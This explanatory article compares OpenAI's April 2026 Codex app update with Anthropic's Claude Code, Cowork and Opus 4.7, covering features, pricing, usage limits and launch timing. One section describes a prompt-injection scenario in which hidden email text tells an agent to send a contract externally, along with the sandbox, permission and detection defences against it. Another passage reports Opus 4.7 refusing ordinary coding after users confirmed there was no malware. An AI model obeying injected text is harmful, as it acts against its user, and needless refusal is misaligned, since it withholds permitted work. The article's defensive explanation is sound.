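Neither Claude Code nor Cowork had a built-in image generator. Users could connect another company's through an MCP server, but they had to find it, set it up and often pay for it separately. Built-in image generation is one of the more useful parts of the update for someone making a slide deck or a game, though it hardly matters to a programmer working on a database.

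The tools for programmers got less press coverage. Codex users could now open a GitHub pull request in the sidebar, read reviewers' comments next to the relevant code and ask Codex to make the changes. They could also connect the app to a remote development machine over SSH, the standard secure way to log in to another computer, though OpenAI labelled this feature an alpha, or early test version. The app could show PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and a new pane listed the agent's plans, its sources and the files it had produced.

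Some of these features probably came out about a week before OpenAI announced them on the 16th as part of a major update. The changelog lists terminal tabs and PDF previews under version 26.410 and comments on pull requests under 26.409, and the app's version numbers seem to follow the calendar.

Anthropic's desktop redesign of 14 April added similar features. According to Noreika, these included a sidebar for running several sessions at once, a terminal, a file editor and panes that users could rearrange. Anthropic's current documentation also describes SSH connections, and a monitor that watches the automatic checks on a pull request, tries to fix any that fail and can merge the code once they pass. Some of what the documentation describes may have come later.

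### One request, several features

In a demonstration for MacStories, OpenAI asked Codex to check Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack (workplace messages) and Notion (shared documents) and "tell me what needs my attention". The request involves no programming and uses most of the new features.

Since the April update, the user can start without choosing a project folder. The harness builds a prompt that contains the request, any saved memories and a list of tools from the four plugins. The loop is then the same as for the failing tests in auth.ts. The model might first request the day's calendar and find a budget meeting at 11. It then searches Gmail and finds a message from finance asking for a figure before the meeting. A colleague has asked for the same figure in Slack, and the budget document in Notion has an unanswered comment. After four or more tool calls, the model writes a reply that puts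 the missing figure at the top of the list.

Someone checking four separate apps would have to make that connection themselves. Memory could improve the answer, for example by recording that the user never wants to hear about a certain newsletter. An automation could repeat the request in the same thread every weekday at eight, so that Codex could leave out what it had reported the day before.

If one of the services had no plugin, Codex could open the app and scroll through it, as it did in the MacStories review. OpenAI advises using a plugin or MCP server first where one exists, and Anthropic has designed Claude to follow the same order. Anthropic explains on its help page that fetching messages through a Slack connection takes seconds, while reading them off the screen takes much longer and leads to more mistakes.

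Cowork could have attempted the same request that day. It had connectors for Slack and Google Calendar, could use the browser or the screen when there was no connector, and could take the assignment from a phone. One of Anthropic's examples in March was a morning briefing that Claude prepares while the user is on the train. Neither company's demonstration shows how often the agent misses something important, and a user who trusts the list may never notice what was left out.

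### Hidden instructions and the permissions against them

The Gmail step also exposes the user to prompt injection, the main danger of letting an agent control a desktop. One of the emails could contain white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to find the latest contract and send it to an outside address. The user can't see this text, but the model receives it in the same prompt as the user's request. Models usually ignore such instructions, but nothing in the way they read text guarantees that they will.

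How much damage an attacker can do depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read email can do little harm beyond giving a bad summary, but one that can click Send in the user's mail program can carry out the attacker's instruction, and the recipient will see a message from the user. OpenAI warns that websites may treat Codex's clicks and form submissions as the user's own.

OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* describes a sandbox around Codex's shell commands, but this sandbox does not cover clicks in other apps. Changes Codex makes in those apps may also not appear on the screen where users review its work. Anthropic writes of Cowork that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". It adds in its safety advice that computer use lacks the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools.

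Both companies rely instead on permission for each app. On a Mac, the user first has to let the agent record the screen and control other programs, and macOS enforces both permissions. Codex then asks before it uses an app, unless the user has chosen "Always allow" for that app. In the Claude Code command line, approval lasts only for the current session, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. Claude's approach is safer for people who click through prompts without thinking, but it is more tedious, and frequent prompts may encourage that habit.

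The companies also set different limits. OpenAI does not let Codex operate terminal programs or Codex itself, since an agent that could type into a terminal could escape the sandbox. Codex also can't enter an administrator's password or approve macOS security prompts. Anthropic lets Claude click in terminals but not type, and first warns the user that allowing this is equivalent to granting full command access. Claude can view browsers and trading platforms through computer use but can't operate them that way, and it uses a separate Chrome extension for web tasks. Codex can operate a browser in which the user is already signed in, so OpenAI tells users to review its actions there as if they had taken those actions themselves.

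Anthropic described one defence that OpenAI did not. While Claude uses a computer, a system scans the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, for signs of an injected instruction. Anthropic says none of its safeguards, including this one, is perfect. It also says that actions in an approved app can affect an unapproved one. For example, if Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the page from opening.

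OpenAI advises users to give Codex one app at a time, close sensitive programs and stay present for tasks involving accounts, payments or passwords. This advice is sensible, but it conflicts with the feature's main attraction, which is that users can do something else while Codex works. A person writing a report in one window will not see what Codex clicks in another.

Scheduled work makes the conflict worse. Anthropic's routines run without approval prompts, and a new routine includes all the user's connected services unless the user removes some. Anyone can open a pull request on a public project, so a routine that reviews pull requests will read text written by strangers. To limit the damage, Anthropic lets a routine save its changes only to branches (separate copies of the code) whose names begin with "claude/", unless the user lifts the restriction. This protects only the code, and a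 routine connected to Slack can still post there under the user's name.

### The staged rollout

OpenAI released the update on 16 April to desktop app users with a ChatGPT login, but many did not get all of it. Computer use worked only on Macs, and OpenAI held it back from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK and Switzerland. Memory and personal suggestions were also unavailable in the EU and the UK, and to Enterprise and Edu customers everywhere. OpenAI said these would follow "soon" and gave no reason for the delay.

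European users waited two months for features OpenAI had said were coming "soon". *Codex CLI in Europe* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the arrival of computer use, memory and the Chrome extension there to 16 June, with memory off by default. OpenAI had brought computer use to Windows in late May, but only in the foreground. The Windows version lacked the ability to work in the background, which had been the biggest difference from Claude in April.

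Large companies, the customers both OpenAI and Anthropic most wanted, waited almost as long for computer use, the feature that led the April headlines. In April, OpenAI mentioned a delay for Enterprise customers only for memory and suggestions, but the changelog shows that they did not get computer use until June either. Anthropic still excludes Team and Enterprise plans from computer use, which it calls a beta, according to its help page.

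### Comparison with Claude Code and Cowork

The table shows what each product could do on 16 April, based mainly on the two companies' announcements and documentation.

| Feature | Codex app | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of desktop apps | New, Mac only | Mac since 23 March, Windows since 3 April | Mac since 23 March, Windows since 3 April |
| Background work with its own cursor | New, several agents at once | No | No, added later |
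| Web browser | New, for local pages and public pages without a login | Local previews, and could act in the user's own browser | Could act in the user's own browser |
| Plugins | Since March, 90 more added | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | New preview, off by default | Instruction file, otherwise unclear | Unclear |
| Scheduled tasks | Since February, now able to continue a thread | Yes, including Routines since 14 April | Yes, by 23 March |
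| Scheduled tasks with the computer off | None announced | Yes, through Routines | None announced |
| Image generation | New | Not built in | Not built in |
| Tasks sent from a phone | No, added in May | Dispatch, since March | Dispatch, since March |
| GitHub work | New tools for review comments | Routines that respond to pull requests | Not a coding product |
| Remote machines over SSH | New, in alpha | Yes in current documentation, unclear for April | Not a coding product |

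Republic World's *OpenAI Supercharges Codex Into ‘AI Super App’* said that Claude Code "lacks image generation and deep automation" and that OpenAI's update addressed both gaps. It was right about images but wrong about automation. Claude Code had gained Routines two days earlier, which could run while the user's computer was off and start in response to events as well as on a schedule. A more accurate criticism would have been that Claude's routines could not continue an earlier conversation.

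Noreika's comparison is less accurate, although it appeared six weeks after the update. Its table gives Claude Code a "No" for computer use, which Anthropic had offered since March. It also lists parallel sessions only for Claude Code, but OpenAI had built the Codex app in February to run several agents at once. Releasebot wrote that Anthropic was reserving computer use for Cowork, but Anthropic's announcement also names Claude Code.

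SiliconANGLE was more accurate when it wrote that Codex was getting "similar features" to Claude's ability to control a computer while the user was away. Codex gained the ability to control a computer that day, but users could not yet direct it from a phone.

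## What did Anthropic release the same day, and was either release a reply to the other?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a new version of its flagship model, and OpenAI announced the Codex update just under three hours later. Neither company built its release in reply to the other's, since both had been preparing for more than a few hours. OpenAI may still have chosen the day with Anthropic in mind, since the press had reported on 14 April that Opus 4.7 could come that week.

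The two releases also changed different things. OpenAI rebuilt much of the Codex app and kept GPT-5.4 as the recommended model, while Anthropic replaced the model and made only small changes to Claude Code.

### What changed in Opus 4.7

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 improved most on the hardest programming tasks, and that early users could hand over work they had previously needed to supervise closely. The model looks for ways to check its work before reporting back, and it makes better use of notes it keeps in files across sessions. Anthropic also said the model did 14% better than Opus 4.6 on complex multi-step tasks and made a third as many tool errors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with benchmark-leading coding and agentic performance* (2026).

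Tool errors matter more as a task gets longer. If 3% of tool calls go wrong, a task with twenty calls has a 54% chance of finishing without an error. At a 1% error rate, the chance is 82%. An agent can often recover from a failed call by trying something else, and Anthropic said Opus 4.7 was better at this too.

The model also accepts larger images, up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge, with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models could handle. This helps with computer use, because an agent has to read small text in screenshots of crowded windows.

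Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than earlier models, which sometimes skipped parts or interpreted them loosely. Anthropic warned that old prompts could now give unexpected results and advised users to revise them. A team with dozens of skills written for Opus 4.6 might have to check them all.

Claude Code gained a new effort level, "xhigh", between "high" and "max". At higher levels, the model reasons more before it answers, which usually improves results but takes longer and uses more tokens. Anthropic made xhigh the default in Claude Code on every plan. It also added a command, /ultrareview, that starts a separate session in which Claude reviews code changes for bugs and design problems. Pro and Max subscribers got three free reviews each. Max subscribers also gained auto mode, in which Claude makes permission decisions itself and interrupts the user less often.

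### The coding scores

Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which measures the share of real problems from open-source software projects that a model fixes. Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2%.

Opus 4.6 had been four points behind GPT-5.4 on this test, so Claude had no lead here to extend, although The Next Web wrote that the release "widens the gap" between Claude and its rivals. Anthropic had been selling more coding tools than OpenAI with a model that did worse on a leading coding test, which suggests that customers had other reasons for their choice too. Much the same thing had puzzled Kharazian, the Ramp economist.

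Opus 4.7 didn't lead on every test. It scored 94.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, effectively tying with a more powerful version of GPT-5.4, which scored 94.4%. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* combines results from many tests into a single index. Opus 4.7 scored 157 on it, one point more than Opus 4.6 and three points less than the OpenAI model of 5 March that Epoch AI lists beside it. Anthropic had the better model for fixing software in April, but probably not the better model overall.

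When Opus 4.7 came out, it was third among the 176 models Epoch AI ranked. Later models have since passed it, and it is now 30th of 240. The best model now scores 173.

### The same price for more tokens

Anthropic kept the price at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but it changed the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The new one can produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text, which raises the cost by the same proportion. At Opus prices, the input for the twenty-call task described earlier, which was 580,000 tokens, could cost as much as $3.92 instead of $2.90, before any caching discount.

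The increase depends on the type of text, and Anthropic said that some types had none. At least one user reported a rise above Anthropic's maximum. Two days after the launch, anabranch (2026) posted *Opus 4.7 to 4.6 Inflation is ~45%* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, with a link to a set of comparisons. A 45% rise would turn the $5 into $7.25.

Opus 4.7 also reasons for longer at the higher effort levels, especially late in a long task, and users pay for that reasoning as output. Subscribers would reach their usage limits sooner with any extra tokens, unless Anthropic raised the limits.

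A task could still cost less if the model needed fewer attempts. If the same text took 35% more tokens, the model would have to read and write about 26% less text to break even. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently at every effort level on its own coding test. In that test the model works alone from a single request. Anthropic cautioned that the result might not hold for interactive coding, where a person keeps adding to the conversation, and advised customers to measure the difference on their own work. The Next Web therefore concluded too quickly that customers were getting better performance "at the same cost".

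### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos

Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not offer to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the launch chart showed Opus 4.7 falling short of Mythos. Anthropic feared that hackers would misuse Mythos, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with coding, visual reasoning improvements* (2026). A week before the Opus launch, Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing, a programme that limited Mythos to a small group (11 organisations, according to The Next Web).

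Anthropic used Opus 4.7 partly as a trial for releasing Mythos later. During training, it tried to reduce Opus 4.7's skill at cyberattacks without reducing its other abilities. It also added safeguards that automatically detect and block requests for prohibited or high-risk cyber work. Security professionals often need to imitate attackers to test a system's defences, so Anthropic invited them to apply for looser restrictions. It said what it learned would help it towards a "broad release of Mythos-class models".

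The safeguards annoyed some paying customers on the first day. ForkLog's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Opus 4.7 for advanced development* (2026) quotes a user who complained that the model suspected everything of being malware and refused to write code even after confirming there was no malware. A Hacker News commenter on the Codex update wrote that they might return to OpenAI if its product didn't do the same.

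Anthropic would probably have sold Mythos, or at least left out safeguards that sent customers towards a rival, if competition alone had decided what it released. It did neither, which is good evidence that safety concerns had some influence. But holding Mythos back was also less of a sacrifice than it looks. Opus 4.7 was already ahead of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, and telling customers about an even better model is a form of advertising. Anthropic was also short of computing power that spring, so it might have struggled to offer a larger model widely, although it did not give this as a reason for holding Mythos back. Competition probably influenced how often Anthropic released models more than which model it was willing to release.

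### Which came first, and by how long?

Press reports disagree about the gap between the Codex and Opus 4.7 announcements. gentic.news' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds macOS Agent, Browser, Memory; 3M Weekly Users* (2026), an AI-generated article, puts it at "just one hour". The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Turns Codex into Super App, Altman Takes Swipe at Anthropic* puts it at "just hours". Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI Just Gave Codex Computer Control and Aimed It at Claude Code* dates the Codex update to 17 April, a day after Opus 4.7.

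Anthropic posted on X at 14:29 UTC, two hours and 49 minutes before OpenAI did at 17:18 (7:29 and 10:18 a.m. in San Francisco, where both companies are based). These times come from the posts' ID numbers, which ForkLog reproduces along with the posts. X builds the time of posting into each ID. Written in binary, the ID without its last 22 digits is a count of milliseconds from a fixed moment in November 2010.

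OpenAI's announcement was online a little before its post on X. Someone had submitted OpenAI's page to Hacker News by 17:12, and digits in the web address of Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app* suggest that the article appeared at exactly 17:00. That is about two and a half hours after Anthropic's post, so "just hours" is right and "one hour" is wrong. The date of 17 April could reflect a time zone difference, since it was already past 2 a.m. in Tokyo when OpenAI posted.

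### Was OpenAI's timing deliberate?

OpenAI could not have put the Codex update together in under three hours. Engadget describes a press briefing where Sottiaux answered questions and a Codex team member demonstrated the new browser. VentureBeat quotes Sottiaux answering a question about OpenAI's plans for the app. Some of the new features had probably reached users a week earlier. Before the launch, TestingCatalog found hidden references to a major update in the Codex app, including a section for managing pull requests and a panel for previewing web pages.

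OpenAI had probably also settled the hour in advance. Companies often brief reporters under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. An article that appears at exactly 17:00 UTC, ten in the morning in San Francisco, fits an embargo better than a hurried response. Unless OpenAI briefed reporters that morning after Anthropic's post, it had chosen the time before it saw the post.

OpenAI could still have known that Opus 4.7 was coming. On 14 April, Palazzolo reported in The Information's *Anthropic is preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7* that the model could arrive as soon as that week. Newsquawk's *Anthropic prepares Opus 4.7 model and AI design tool, The Information reports* relayed the story to investors. OpenAI therefore had about two days to bring forward or delay its nearly finished update, though the report gave no exact release date.

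Some Hacker News commenters were sure that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic. One thought the company had felt pressure to post something after Opus 4.7. Another, joking about wearing a tin foil hat, suggested that OpenAI always keeps two or three finished products in reserve to "steal some thunder" from competitors. Neither offered evidence. ForkLog covered the Codex update under the heading "OpenAI's response", but the order of the announcements only weakly supports that description.

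The shared release date is also more likely to be a coincidence because both companies release products so often. If each made one large announcement a week, on a random working day, they would share a day about one week in five. Anthropic had released Routines and a new desktop app only two days earlier. On 16 April, OpenAI also announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug research, and Google released a speech model.

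OpenAI benefited from the timing, whether or not it planned it. Many outlets that covered Opus 4.7 that day also had the Codex update to cover, and ForkLog put the two in one article. Nothing public shows that OpenAI moved the launch date. It most likely had the update ready for mid-April and was at least content to launch it in the same week as Opus 4.7.

There is even less reason to think Anthropic was replying to OpenAI. It announced first, and The Information had known about the model two days earlier. Anthropic could have guessed from hidden references in the Codex app that an update was coming, but there is no sign it changed its plans.

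### The same-day releases of 5 February

The two companies had already released coding models on the same day once that year. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex minutes later, according to Ropek (2026) in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model only minutes after Anthropic drops its own*. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* described OpenAI's announcement as "timed to land at the exact same moment". Both companies were about to run competing advertisements during the Super Bowl that Sunday.

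The evidence for deliberate timing is much stronger for the February releases, which came minutes apart. Two companies that each release something every week will often do so on the same day by chance, but rarely within minutes of each other. Still, both may have favoured the same hour of the morning, when American reporters are at work, and if one company did adjust its schedule, the short gap doesn't show which. In April, Anthropic published at 7:30 a.m. San Francisco time and OpenAI at about 10 a.m., so they were not using the same slot.

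February's releases also competed directly, since a developer could give both models the same task that afternoon and compare the results, whereas April's were a model and an app. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, came out on 23 April, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that this was just a week after Anthropic's. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in that week either, but it was a much closer match for Opus 4.7 than the Codex update had been. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told reporters that it was a "faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens" than GPT-5.4, which would have appealed to Claude users whose bills had just gone up.

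## What did Sam Altman say about Anthropic, and was the jab fair?

Altman joked about a coding agent that limits its users and makes them use worse models. He didn't name Anthropic, but Claude Code subscribers had been making the same complaints for weeks, and Anthropic later confirmed several of the problems. The joke was less fair in implying that Codex was different, because Codex subscribers were complaining about tighter limits that same month, and OpenAI cut their allowances again in the autumn.

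### The post and its target

Soon after the Codex update, Altman reposted a message on X from Sottiaux, the head of Codex, apparently about not wanting users to face tighter limits after the update. Altman wrote, "I am happy everyone is switching to Codex", then warned Sottiaux, "if you start rate limiting me or making me use worse models…" The Bridge Chronicle, which gives the fullest version of the post, ends its quotation there. OpenAI's chief executive was jokingly talking to his own employee like a customer who might leave.

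The Bridge Chronicle and Republic World both said that many people read the post as a jab at Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, though neither named any of them. They gave the same two reasons. Claude Code users had been reaching their limits much faster than before, and Anthropic had advised some of them to switch to less powerful models. The second reason is more convincing because Anthropic had given that advice only two weeks earlier.

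Altman had also criticised Anthropic in February, in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman responds to Anthropic's 'funny' Super Bowl ads*. He wrote that the company "serves an expensive product to rich people" and complained that it blocked OpenAI from using its coding product. At a summit in India earlier in the year, he and Amodei did not join hands when other AI leaders did. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes the two sharing a stage with India's prime minister, although Republic World wrote that they had refused to share one.

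### What Claude subscribers were complaining about

Claude subscribers have two main usage limits, one per five-hour session and one per week. On 26 March Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, cited "growing demand" when he announced that users would use up their session limit faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. The weekly limits stayed the same. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) quotes his estimate that about 7% of users would reach session limits they would not have reached before.

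The change was badly timed. According to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), the company had doubled five-hour allowances outside those peak hours from 13 to 28 March. When the promotion ended, people who worked in the evenings saw their allowance halve, although Anthropic had only restored the normal limit.

At the start of April, Lydia Hallie, a product lead at Anthropic, apologised and gave two main causes for Claude Code's usage drain: peak-hour limits and sessions with very long contexts. She said Anthropic had fixed some bugs but that none had led to overcharging. She advised subscribers on the $20 Pro plan to start with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the stronger Opus 4.6, because Opus used up the limits about twice as fast, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*. This advice was almost certainly what Altman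 meant by "worse models".

Hallie also suggested using less reasoning for easy tasks, keeping context windows smaller, and starting a new session instead of resuming one that had been idle for about an hour. The advice was practical, but it annoyed people who were paying for Opus. One of them summed it up as "you're holding it wrong" (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

One cause, still undiscovered, was a bug that Anthropic had introduced on 26 March, the day Shihipar announced the tighter limits. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, explains that when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save tokens. Instead it kept clearing it on every later turn. The model lost its record of why it had made earlier choices, and caching often failed because the earlier part of the prompt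 kept changing.

Failed caching can use up an allowance quickly. In the twenty-call task described earlier, the model has to process 48,000 tokens from scratch if caching always works, and 580,000 if it never does. Caching that never works is the extreme case, and Anthropic didn't say how much of users' allowances the bug had used up, but it believed the bug was behind the reports of fast-draining limits. If so, Hallie was right to warn against resuming idle sessions, but a bug was still draining allowances when she wrote. The bug can't explain all the complaints, because it was only eight days old on 3 April, when PiunikaWeb reported that they had been going on for weeks.

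### Had Claude become worse?

Many users also thought Opus itself had gotten worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, cites an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. It found that Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing almost immediately, and was making more mistakes. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that some of the data had been misread, because Anthropic had hidden the model's full reasoning without reducing it.

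But Anthropic had lowered the default effort level from high to medium on 4 March. It said that Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, and that medium effort also made users' limits last longer. Claude Code users could change the setting back, but most kept the default. Nolan reported that Pro subscribers using Cowork or the desktop app couldn't change it. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and later called the March change "the wrong tradeoff".

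By 16 April, the day of the Codex update, Anthropic had fixed both the effort setting and the caching bug. But that same day it introduced a third fault, an instruction for the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. One of Anthropic's tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in code quality. She also cites tests by a second firm, Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, against 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. Veracode's figures show little decline, but they compare models, and Anthropic's faults were mostly in the software around the models. Developers who connected directly to the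 models were unaffected.

Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with the record if "models" means only the models themselves, but many subscribers did get a weaker agent for about a month, partly because Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting. Gergely raised the possibility that it did this to save computing power, noting that the lower setting conveniently had that effect, but this motive is unproven.

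As a first remedy, Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage on 23 April. On 6 May it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans and ended the peak-hour reduction, which had lasted about six weeks. It could do this partly because it had agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 chips. A week later it raised weekly limits by 50%, an offer it extended to 19 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026).

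### Why coding agents have limits

A flat subscription works best when customers use similar amounts. People using a chatbot have to read the answers and think of new questions, which limits their use. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) puts a person's use at dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, whereas an autonomous coding agent can make thousands of requests. According to Tessl, Anthropic said in 2025 that one customer on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of model usage. Anthropic introduced weekly limits that August.

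A weekly limit caps how much one subscriber can cost the company, while a five-hour limit spreads out demand. Spreading out demand matters because the company needs enough chips for its busiest hour and can't store unused capacity from the night before. This is also why Shihipar suggested moving heavy background jobs out of the morning peak.

Anthropic was short of chips because it had grown faster than it planned. Amodei said on 6 May that the company had prepared for tenfold growth and seen about eightyfold. The shortage also affected reliability. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown*, the service for developers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which means it was down for almost 23 hours. The usual standard for cloud services, 99.99%, allows about 13 minutes over the same period. David Hsu, the founder of the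 software company Retool, preferred Opus 4.6 but moved to OpenAI because Anthropic "just goes down all the time".

Asplund compares this to a fashionable nightclub whose growing queue drives people to another club. The company with the best model attracts more developers, limits tighten and service gets worse, and annoyed developers switch to its competitor. Codex was gaining from this cycle in April, but if Asplund is right, OpenAI would have the same problems once enough people had switched.

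### The Pro plan test and "ok boomer"

Five days after the Codex update, Anthropic gave Altman something else to criticize. On the afternoon of 21 April, its pricing page began listing Claude Code as unavailable on the $20 Pro plan. New customers would have needed a Max plan, which started at $100 a month. Anthropic made no announcement, but *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan* (Zitron, 2026) documented that it changed its support pages to match.

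Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said on X that this was "a small test on ~2% of new prosumer signups" and did not affect existing subscribers. Few people found this convincing, since everyone could see the new pricing page. Anthropic reversed the public changes within hours, and Avasare said it had been a mistake to show them to people outside the test. He didn't say the test had ended. In May, Gergely reported that a developer on the Pro plan had lost access to Claude Code days after subscribing.

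Altman replied to Avasare with "ok boomer", a phrase younger people use to dismiss older people as out of touch (richnerds, *Anthropic's Claude Code 'Rug Pull'*). Sottiaux promised that Codex would stay in both the free plan and the $20 Plus plan and wrote, "We have the compute and efficient models to support it." He also promised to consult users well before any important change. Altman (2026) reposted Sottiaux's message with the comment "We want you to have a lot of AI!" Earlier that day, Altman (2026) had announced that OpenAI would reset Codex limits to celebrate passing 4 million users.

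The contrast swayed at least one influential customer. Willison, who was paying $200 a month for Claude, wrote in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (2026) that he couldn't teach journalists to use a tool that cost them $100 a month, and that Codex now looked "a much safer bet" for his teaching.

Anthropic handled the test badly, but "ok boomer" did not address Avasare's point that usage had changed a lot and that "our current plans weren't built for this", because the Max plan predated Claude Code and Cowork. GitHub gave almost the same reason when it tightened the limits on its coding assistant, Copilot, and stopped accepting new individual subscribers. Willison (2026), in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*, noted that GitHub made these changes on the same day as the Pro plan confusion and, unlike Anthropic, announced them officially.

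### Codex's limits in April

Two weeks before Altman's joke, on 2 April, OpenAI began charging for Codex by tokens instead of by message on its Plus, Pro and Business plans, according to the price list Willison quotes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. Under per-message pricing, a request that took the agent an hour could cost the same as a quick question, so the change removed an advantage for the heaviest users.

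On OpenAI's own forum, in the *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread*, a Plus subscriber wrote that the weekly allowance used to last at least five days and now ran out in two. Another user was willing to accept OpenAI's halving of the weekly quota but said the five-hour limit interrupted long jobs. Forum threads attract unhappy customers, so these posts can't show how common the problem was, but the first writer dated the change to early April, which fits the new pricing.

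OpenAI compensated users by resetting their allowances. On 8 April it reset everyone's allowance to mark 3 million weekly users and promised to do so again at each further million up to 10 million (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI 3 Million Users*). A reset greatly helps someone who has just used up the week's allowance but does almost nothing for someone who has barely started it. The resets are generous, but users can't plan their work around them.

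### July: more demand and looser limits

On 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks that shared an allowance with Codex. User numbers jumped, and within 48 hours traffic was about twice its previous peak, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*). Altman warned that the service might be unstable.

On 12 July Sottiaux listed what OpenAI had done about it. The company had cut the context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, saying that the larger size had caused unexpected billing problems. It had also withdrawn an experimental reasoning setting, code-named "juice", and stopped the model from starting too many agents at its highest reasoning level. More efficient computing gave each subscriber about 10% more capacity.

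The smaller window was a loss for people with long tasks. If each call adds 2,000 tokens to a prompt that starts at 10,000, the harness has to compact the conversation after about 130 calls instead of about 180. Some users called the change a hidden downgrade, while others praised Sottiaux for explaining the trade-offs. He had promised in April to consult users well ahead of important changes, but he could hardly do that within three days of a launch.

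OpenAI was also more generous than Anthropic had been in the spring. It temporarily removed the five-hour limit for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers and reset allowances repeatedly as user numbers rose. At 7 million users it gave people a reset they could save for later, according to *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). Removing the five-hour limit let subscribers use their weekly allowance faster but did not enlarge it, and Sottiaux acknowledged that the most demanding tasks used it up very quickly.

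Anthropic had meanwhile limited subscribers to using half their weekly allowance on its new model, Claude Fable 5, and kept postponing the date when that access would end. Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users "simply due to the uncertainty" this caused. On 10 July Altman returned to the theme of his April joke, mocking an Anthropic video about asking hard questions. He suggested that customers could ask them only if Anthropic considered those customers good enough not to be downgraded or refused access. The April joke had been fairly accurate about Anthropic, and this one also had some basis, but Anthropic had reset its users' limits the night before.

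### The end of the resets

OpenAI soon became less generous. At its developer conference in the autumn, Sottiaux held up a physical reset button, and the audience cheered when someone pressed it. Then, on 31 October, OpenAI combined the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex and began measuring both in tokens. The frequent resets stopped around the same time, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (梁 (2026), in *赛博义父终于扛不住了*).

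The article attributes the change to scarce computing power and cost. It says a $200 Pro subscription could yield about $10,000 worth of use at the prices developers pay, so a subscriber who used it all paid about 2% of the list price. OpenAI's costs are presumably below list price, but a fiftyfold gap is hard to sustain. The company also cut allowances, retired older models and, in November, closed shared and resold accounts from countries where subscriptions were cheaper. By then Sottiaux had handed over answering users' complaints to a colleague, Andrew Ambrosino.

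## What did "AI super app" mean, and did Codex become one?

OpenAI used "super app" to mean a desktop program that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas. The April Codex app did not fit that description, since it lacked ChatGPT and had only a limited browser. In July OpenAI turned it into a new ChatGPT desktop app with chat, an office agent, Codex and a browser. The Codex app therefore became the base of a super app in OpenAI's sense, but under ChatGPT's name, and Codex went back to being mainly the part for programmers.

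### From WeChat to OpenAI's plan

"Super app" usually means something broader. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's new 'super app' boss hopes to persuade users*, gives the examples of WeChat and Alipay, Chinese apps that combine messaging, payments, food delivery, ride-hailing and shopping, so their users rarely need to open anything else. Western companies have mostly failed to build an equivalent, partly because Americans and Europeans are used to switching between specialised apps.

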